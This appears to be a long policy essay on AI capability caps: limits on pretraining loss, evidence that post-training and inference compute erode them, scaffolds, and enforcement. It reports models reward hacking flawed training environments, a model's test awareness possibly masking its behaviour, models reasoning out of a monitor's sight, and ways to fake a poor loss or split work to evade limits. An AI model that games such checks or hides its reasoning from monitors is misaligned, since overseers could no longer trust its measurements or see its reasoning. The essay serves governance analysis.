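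Companies may not have long to agree on a limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model was already at 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, in February or March 2027. At the older rate, this would take one and a half to two and a half years. The date is uncertain because the steeper line covers less than a year of models, but a limit that takes a year to negotiate would probably come too late.

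According to 机器之心, OpenAI sees several advantages in loss over ordinary tests. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in a single number, and it does not max out after a year or two as benchmarks do. It can warn of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers also know the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they can stop before the stage that may make a model dangerous.

Pachocki himself names four problems with the idea, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

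- Companies' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on. Nobody can work out from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can break into a bank.
- Loss leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- The floor is unknown. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The problem of comparing losses between companies is mostly technical. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses are 0.92 and 0.67. The second would seem to have passed the limit although it predicts no better. Several people associated with OpenAI replied that this is easy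 to adjust for, and they seem to be right. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the effect, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared test text. Anthropic's published losses fall from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026, but for now only the shape of that curve can be compared with OpenAI's, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

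### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea a company position in *People must remain in control of the future*. The paper argues that AI should leave people in control of their own future, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin summarises its two principles as follows. Limits on superintelligence relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

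The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that it gives no number for that threshold, names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty. The authors leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They offer some evidence that they are serious about the proposal, since OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

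In a short commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh, but it identifies a real difference from the caps that Aguirre and the AI Futures Project want, which stop at a level of human ability. Altman and Brockman accept superintelligence in principle and want its lead over people to stay within bounds that can widen. They give no number for those bounds, so no model would yet be in breach.

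### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss is blind to reinforcement learning, which comes later. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

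| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3, which went through heavy reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o by 15.5 and 22 points with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored 12 points below o3. If OpenAI had adopted a loss limit of 0.90 in 2023, it could still have built o3, but GPT-4.5 would have broken the rule.

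The same is true of Claude Sonnet. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A regulator who sees a very low loss can be fairly sure that the model is, or could easily become, very capable. But for a cap to work, the regulator needs to know that permitted models are not too capable, and a high loss doesn't establish that.

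Index scores are not strictly comparable between the companies because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup. Comparisons among OpenAI's own models should be safer. The scale is also not quite the same as Epoch's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own. Still, differences of 12 and 22 points between models from the same company seem too large for these details to explain.

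Pretraining loss tracked progress better in 2026 than in earlier years. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.225 and scores 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, has a loss of 0.237 and scores 179.4.

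But even in 2026, loss and capability were only loosely related. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 4.7 points. According to 机器之心, METR found that capability scores did not accelerate as sharply as OpenAI's loss did. Because a given drop in loss did not correspond to a fixed gain in capability, regulators could not calculate which loss limit would hold capability below expert level.

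### Making a model's loss look worse

Kaplan also objects that companies could raise their measured loss with almost no sacrifice. Developers normally make ever smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule and let later training make up the difference. It could also add other training goals, use methods such as text diffusion that do not aim directly at predicting the next token, or neglect the format of the test text. According to 机器之心, he thinks none of this would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

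In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model to put 10% of its probability, at every step, on a junk token that never occurs in real text. All the other probabilities shrink by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. A model whose true loss is 0.70 now measures about 0.81, well above the 0.68 to 0.70 window. When customers use the model, a line of code ignores the junk token, which restores the original probabilities.

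An auditor would catch that trick quickly. Larsen and colleagues give a similar case, a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in real text, yet it could be extremely capable. They would have technical auditors read the training code and datasets, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They worry more that some changes may be hard to classify as cheating. If a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once because this works better, their loss on the old measure may rise even though the company isn't trying to evade the limit.

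Kaplan argues that a company would find it harder to fake a poor score on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index than a poor pretraining loss. Customers and staff do not value a low loss in itself, so a company gives up nothing by making it worse. To get a low capability score, the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the result. This seems right for a finished product, though a company could still withhold its best internal setup from testers.

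In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says perplexity is very easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages the result on a known dataset.

### More reinforcement learning in place of pretraining

Kaplan also warns that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by putting smaller, cheaper pretrained models through much more intense reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into this later stage, where the limit does not apply.

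He thinks this would be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Anthropic runs reinforcement learning on thousands of artificial tasks, which developers call environments. If an environment's scoring is flawed, the model can learn to raise its score without doing the work, and more intense training strengthens the habit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

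To support the claim that better pretraining helps, 机器之心 reports scores for four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. An automated audit rated how often each model acted against its developers' intentions, so lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. His explanation is that a smarter pretrained model draws broader lessons from its training in good behaviour.

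This evidence is weak, and he calls it preliminary. It covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could, but he expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. Whether a loss limit would make AI safer therefore depends partly on which of the two stages does more to make models hard to control, and that is still an open empirical question. If Kaplan is right, the erosion of a loss cap would increase risk as well as capability, because companies would get around the cap by the more dangerous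 route.

### A test on open-weight models

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026) estimates how fast a loss limit would erode, which none of the above establishes. Open-weight models suit this purpose because researchers can download the pretrained version and measure its loss themselves.

The sample consists of every reasoning model with both a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an available pretrained version, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. The test texts all dated from after the models' training data ended, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for the different ways in which models split text into tokens. He then fitted a straight-line equation:

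ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model scores than one with the same loss released a year earlier. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models of their time improved by 13.3 points a year. Models with the same loss improved by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75%. Ivanov infers that if the result carried over to the leading companies, capping loss could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress.

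On this scale the margin is a number of points, and dividing it by the yearly rate of improvement gives the time it lasts. Suppose the best permitted model is 10 ECI points below the forbidden level:

- With no limit on loss, the margin lasts 10 / 13.3 = 0.75 years.
- With loss frozen, it lasts 10 / 6.9 = 1.4 years.

The limit adds about eight months. The frozen margin lasts 1.1 years at one end of the confidence interval and 2.1 years at the other. A margin of 20 points would double all these times.

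The philosopher Toby Ord's criticism of OpenAI's graph does not seem to matter much here. Ord pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that newer models train more heavily on code, so their loss might exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov calculated loss on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material) and got similar results from each. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate further, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

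### Would the result hold for closed companies under a real cap?

Ivanov is unsure that it would, and there are reasons to think the estimate could be too low or too high. The companies in the sample spent money and staff on improving pretraining. Under a cap, they would have little reason to do so and would move those resources to post-training and inference compute. The fixed-loss rate could then rise well above 6.9 points a year. OpenAI's 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3, which came with almost no change in loss, suggests that the rate can be high.

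On the other hand, post-training may need better pretrained models to keep producing gains. The sample also starts in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and the easiest improvements were still available. Some of the open-weight gain may also come from training on the outputs of stronger closed models, which a company at the frontier cannot do.

How long a margin lasts also depends on the pace of progress before the limit. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points on the company's own index between August and November 2026. If points on the two indexes are worth about the same, the company would use up a 10-point margin in three months without a limit, and in about six months if a loss limit halved the pace.

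Regulators could try to compensate by tightening the limit every year, as they could with a compute threshold. Each new generation of pretrained models would then have to be worse at predicting text than the last. But companies could keep applying better post-training to the pretrained models they had built under the old limit, so a tightening limit would work only if it also applied to existing models.

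### The case for adopting it anyway

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the Plan A scenario, considered a simple version of a loss limit in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap. If so, a loss limit might not stop the development it is meant to prevent. But they see this as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one. Unless it crowds out better rules, an incomplete standard still slows some development, and companies can build on it.

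Their other main worry is overhang. A limit on loss does not stop research into better pretraining, so companies would keep finding algorithms they were not allowed to use fully. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised this concern too. If the compute needed for a given loss fell threefold a year, a company that kept to the limit for two years would need only a ninth of the original compute to reach the same loss when the limit ended. Someone could also steal or leak the algorithms in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues answer that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up an overhang, and that this one is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

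Stein-Perlman is more critical, arguing in the same comment thread that it is crucial to limit AI research itself and that restricting model creation is a fundamentally bad way to set the pace. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doubts anyone will soon. This is a particular problem for Pachocki's milestone because companies would have to agree on when they had reached it.

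The people who favour the metric mostly want it as one measurement among several. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz thinks it misses at least half the picture but is still highly useful, even if at first people can compare only models from the same company. Both wrote before Anthropic's reply, which does not contradict them. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside the abilities of finished models and the speed of AI research. This would answer his first objection, because capability scores would show a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3. Someone would also have to run the tests and decide when a company had exceeded a limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post names nobody to do this.

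## Inference compute and scaffolding: more capability from an unchanged model

Training-compute thresholds and limits on pretraining loss apply only while a developer is building a model. Afterwards, users can make the same model more capable by running it longer or putting better software around it. A one-time test before release can also miss these gains.

### Longer reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one if the model has to answer at once. When the model writes out intermediate steps first, each new token can build on the earlier ones, and the total computation grows with the length of the reasoning. The model can also reread a step, find a mistake and try something else.

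This matters most on long tasks, where small error rates compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the whole task 0.95^20 of the time, or 36%. If it uses extra tokens to check its work and corrects half its mistakes, its success rate rises to 97.5% per step and 60% for the whole task.

Reasoning models learn in post-training to reason at length. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a plain model of similar size would need about ten times the training compute to match them on some mathematics and science tests. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the paper as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Part of the tenfold gain comes from the extra training, but once a model has learned to reason at length,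 users can get more of the benefit by paying for more tokens.

### Many attempts and a checker

A user can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, all 100 tries fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The user still has to find a correct answer among the 100. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, the user gets a correct answer the full 87% of the time. The result is much worse if the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. On each try, the chance of a correct accepted answer is 2%, and the chance of a wrong accepted answer is 0.98 × 5%, or 4.9%. The user therefore ends up with a correct answer about 29% of the time (2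 / 6.9).

| How the user picks an answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker, 100 tries | 87% |
| Checker that also accepts 5% of wrong answers | 29% |
| At random | 2% |

With the imperfect checker, going from 100 tries to 1,000 hardly helps, because the checker accepts more wrong answers along with the right ones. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if the model gives one particular wrong answer 3% of the time and the right answer less often.

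The 87% figure also holds only if every problem is equally hard. Enough tries make a model almost certain to solve a problem it rarely gets right, but they don't help with one it can never solve. Suppose a model solves 2% of a test's problems on average because it has a 4% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. With a hundred tries at each problem, it will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% of the test.

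The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much a checker improves results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), it ran six models on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In half of the runs, the software told the model after each submission whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it.

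Even the 9.3 points overstate the model's performance in ordinary use, because the researchers gave it credit if any of its answers was correct, and a user wouldn't know which one that was. When they counted only the first or last answer, the scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, however, another language model recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers, so better AI judges may extend repeated sampling to fields that have no formal checker.

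The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens. Splitting the tokens this way raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, again counting a problem as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. Newer models seem to make better use of a single long run.

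### What scaffolds add

The simplest scaffold is a loop. The model writes its next step, such as running a program. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses another step. The tools do work that the model would otherwise have to do itself, and they give it feedback. For example, a model that can run its own code can test it within seconds.

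Scaffolds can also add memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long project eventually exceeds that limit. AISI's scaffold replaced the older part of a run with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Other scaffolds keep notes in files and retrieve the ones relevant to the current step.

Planning software divides a large job into smaller ones and sets their order. It can give each part to a separate copy of the model, have other copies check for errors, and send the work back for revision. Running several copies costs more, but the work finishes sooner, and a fresh copy may catch a mistake that the first one kept building on.

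MIRA, a research scaffold from Meta, combines several of these features. One copy of the model reads the project's records and writes a work order for the next investigation. A fresh copy carries it out, saves its results and writes a handover note. Both then start again with empty contexts, with only the files carried over. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA with GPT-5.5 on 30 advanced mathematical olympiad problems that require full proofs. The average score rose from 67.1% without the scaffold to 100% with it, in each of three trials.

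Much of this gain came from working longer. Every setup had the same time available, but plain GPT-5.5 stopped much earlier. When the researchers forced it to continue until it had written as many tokens as MIRA, most of the gap disappeared. The rest was concentrated in four problems, on which plain GPT-5.5 kept repairing a failing line of proof while MIRA more often went back and tried another. So the scaffold made the model use its computation better as well as use more of it.

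### How much a larger budget adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to put such gains on one scale. It collects published results for methods that improve a finished model and calculates the compute-equivalent gain of each. Most gains exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. LATS, a scaffold in which the model searches through possible solutions and learns from failed ones, had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test and cost about 80 times as much to run.

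These are rough figures. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, each gain applies only to particular tests, and some of the methods surveyed fine-tune the model's weights. The researchers also could not tell how far the gains from different methods add up.

AISI's experiment from June 2026 is better evidence because it held the models and the scaffold fixed and varied the token budget. It compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones:

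| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest averages hide big differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the programming benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, and increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, though, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. Extra tokens seem to help most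 when a model can test and correct its work, which it usually can't do with medical advice.

AISI also measured time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier found that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so by that measure the larger budget equalled about 13 months of progress. A regulator who tested only at the smaller budget would underestimate these models by roughly a year of progress.

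The gap between what models can do with small and large token budgets may be widening. Among models from the previous year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the tasks on which newer models are better. According to AISI, an AI system uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. AISI has tested this relationship only in cybersecurity and software, and there is a lot of variation around it.

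Some testers now allow budgets on that scale. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark it developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines and failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, which is at most about 4% of what this run cost. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, which could inflate the scores, but they also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of remembering.

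### How much the scaffold adds

Studies that change only the scaffold disagree about how much it matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by as much as 28 points. On those questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although the researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. A scaffold that runs copies of the model as a team helped the Claude models but not those from Google and OpenAI, so a scaffold that works well for one company's models may not help another's.

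The largest gains come from *StarHarness* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to automatically improve a scaffold for office and IT work, then gave the scaffold to other models without further changes. On ITBench, a set of IT operations tasks, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 33.1% to 79.4%. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, rose from 25.6% to 70.0%, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 scored 50.8% without the scaffold. On a second benchmark, the gains were between 10.7 and 20.6 points. A published scaffold like this can raise the capability of many approved models at once, including open-weight ones.

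Other comparisons found little gain in capability from changing the scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether two popular commercial coding scaffolds let models complete longer tasks. Claude Code beat METR's own simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold changed the share of tasks a given model solved by at most 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task varied by up to 40 times.

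A likely explanation is that METR's simple scaffolds already gave the models most of what they needed for programming. A new scaffold helps more when the old one lacks an important tool, or when the model gives up too early. This makes the gains from scaffolding hard to bound in advance. A tester who finds little difference between five scaffolds still doesn't know how a sixth would perform.

### A proof on the third day

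In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) showed that a research system it had built around an Anthropic model could prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing since 2008. The system ran instances of the model, which was not available to the public, and had a complete proof on the third day of the run (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026).

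The conjecture grew out of a question about how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and reads the string T times. Its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits, with degree d of at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, meaning that flipping the bit changes the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance.

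If that is true, an ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer on nearly all strings by reading a modest number of bits. The proof therefore rules out exponential savings in reads on random strings. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most researchers did not expect such speedups, and that the result does not change how to build quantum computers. The problem was still hard, and in 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

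Mathematics suits this kind of system especially well because proofs can be checked almost perfectly. The program Lean verified every step of the proof, so PSI could let its system fail as often as necessary without accepting a wrong proof. PSI then had the system work on related problems, during which the system improved its result twice.

PSI did this without training a frontier model. Laws that apply to whoever trains a model would place duties on Anthropic, although PSI built the system that found the proof. A test of the model alone would not have covered PSI's software, or three days of work on one problem. But PSI reports no run of the same model without its system, so outsiders can't tell how much the scaffold contributed. The model might have found the proof with a simple loop and enough time.

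OpenAI's manuscripts from the previous month make that possibility hard to dismiss. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. The major results included an upper bound of 9/4 on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. In November, OpenAI proved that this bound cannot be improved, Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

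A single prompt leaves little room for an elaborate research system to direct the work, so these results probably come more from the model itself. The model may still have reasoned for a very long time after each prompt. OpenAI also had many chances to succeed, because it tried many problems and the model made reportable progress on only about 9% of them. This resembles the many-attempts case, except that the attempts were spread over different problems.

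To enforce a capability cap, regulators can concentrate on the few companies that train frontier models if most of the ability comes from the model. If most of it comes from the research system, they also have to watch those companies' customers. PSI's proof and OpenAI's manuscripts come from different models working on different problems, so they don't show which contributes more. Samanta and colleagues' experiment suggests that a strong model can solve most of the problems with enough tokens, and that a good scaffold matters on the few hardest.

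### Does this channel limit itself?

Returns to inference compute diminish, which is one reason to worry less. In the many-attempts example, the first 100 tries give an 87% chance of success and the next 100 add only 11 percentage points. Ruiloba Portilla plotted the scores of many models against the tokens they used and found that performance levelled off in every period he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget, so someone who wants the best performance still needs a large training run.

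He also estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to compensate. The increase was smaller in his main example, a test of graduate-level science questions, where models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million instead of 111,300). *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an older estimate, consistent with both figures, that using 10 times the inference compute is equivalent to using between 3 and 10 times the training compute.

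Even at a rate of 25 to 1, extra inference compute would substantially weaken a compute cap, since using 100 times as much is equivalent to about 27 times the training compute. In the breach-time formula, with a hundredfold margin and algorithms improving threefold a year, k = 27 reduces how long the cap lasts from 4.2 years to 1.2. This assumes that the exchange rate holds over the whole hundredfold increase and that performance does not level off first.

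Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the inference compute to match one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make this less likely, but he also finds that the number of tokens at which performance peaks has generally grown over time. In AISI's experiment, the two oldest models' performance on FrontierMath levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving at larger budgets. Ord adds that companies are working on ways to use far more inference compute before performance levels off.

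Cost also limits the use of extra inference compute. If each task needs 100 times as much, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks, so the first expert-level systems might be too expensive to replace many people. This could protect society from sudden mass deployment, but it offers little protection against someone who needs the extra ability only a few times. Ord points out that a user could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a handful of important problems. Someone who stole a model might easily afford the compute for a single dangerous answer, even though running a business with it would mean paying for that compute on every task.

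The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that it fell by a median factor of 73 per year across a broad set of benchmarks. Excluding one distorted data series and weighting the others by their precision lowered this to 27. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50.

Falling prices can cancel out diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points to a score. At constant prices, each additional 10 points requires ten times the spending. If the price of tokens falls tenfold a year, the same budget buys another 10 points every year until performance levels off.

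These price estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which each year is usually a newer model, so they don't quite describe a frozen one. If developers kept running the same weights, the price would fall only through cheaper chips and better ways of serving the model. If hardware costs fell 30% a year, as Aguirre cites, and nothing else improved, an inference bill 25 times today's normal bill would take nine years to shrink to that level, compared with nine months if prices fell 73-fold a year.

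A real cap would probably be closer to the faster case, because it would forbid models above the ceiling while developers kept making cheaper models just below it. Users could then run a cheap model for 25 times as long at a price they already pay. To keep inference expensive, regulators would have to slow progress below the ceiling too, which most supporters of a cap do not want.

### Hardware that inspectors can watch

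The largest inference runs need a lot of hardware, which could help enforce a cap. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous amount of inference takes significant compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring to enforce a training limit.

Whether monitoring works depends on the task. A small server processing 1,000 tokens a second, an illustrative figure, would get through AISI's 50 million tokens in about 14 hours. Epoch AI's current MirrorCode budget of 10 billion tokens would take the same server 116 days, or 17 such servers about a week. Neither one server nor 17 would stand out next to the data centres that train frontier models. Monitoring could catch somebody running a million expert-level copies of a model, but would probably miss somebody using one copy to solve one hard problem.

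Barnett thinks inference is much harder to restrain than training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but then run on a single cluster with only a few. If a model is dangerous even when run on a few chips, inspectors have to find and watch every small cluster that could run it. He therefore thinks governments should prevent dangerous models from being created.

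Inference is also easier than training to spread across locations. A training run works best with all its chips in one place, constantly exchanging data, but chips working on separate attempts at a problem need to exchange very little. Ord expects this to weaken data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers, and export controls on chips.

### Limits per task, user or cluster

The company that runs a model can easily limit the tokens used per task, since it already counts tokens for billing. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per cybersecurity task, the best models in AISI's tests would have had a time horizon of about 2 hours instead of 14. A per-task limit is one of the few limits that act directly on inference compute, and a regulator could check it against billing records.

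But the company can't reliably tell from the requests it sees where one task ends and another begins. A user who reaches the limit can save the unfinished work and start a new session. MIRA already works roughly this way, since each investigation begins with an empty context and a set of notes. Splitting a task is somewhat less efficient because the model has to reread the notes in every new session, but the user can keep doing it indefinitely.

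A token limit also controls capability only loosely. Coding scaffolds can differ 40-fold in the tokens they use per solved task, so a limit that stops a wasteful scaffold may hardly affect an efficient one. Developers would have a strong reason to build efficient scaffolds, and the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit.

A per-user limit prevents the simplest form of splitting because the company adds up all of a customer's usage, but the company must know who its customers are. Ansari rates identity checks for large-scale compute as feasible in the near term, and describes a proposal in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold. The providers would not need to read the customer's data or code.

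The main way around the limit is to divide the work among several providers or countries, none of which sees the total. Opening accounts in the names of friends or shell companies would have the same effect. To prevent this, providers would have to share customer records, and rival companies and governments may refuse. The limit also has to leave room for legitimate heavy users. A hospital group with 10,000 employees may use more tokens in a day than PSI did in three, so a limit high enough for the hospitals would also let a small team use that many tokens on one problem. Regulators could license exceptions, but they would then have to judge what each customer is trying to do.

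Limits per cluster do not depend on accounts. Inspectors can estimate how much computing a site does from cloud records and electricity consumption. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. To enforce a limit on inference, inspectors would also need to know which model was running and how much computation went into each problem. They can't work out the computation per problem from electricity consumption, which can be the same for 10,000 customers with small questions as for one customer with a very large one.

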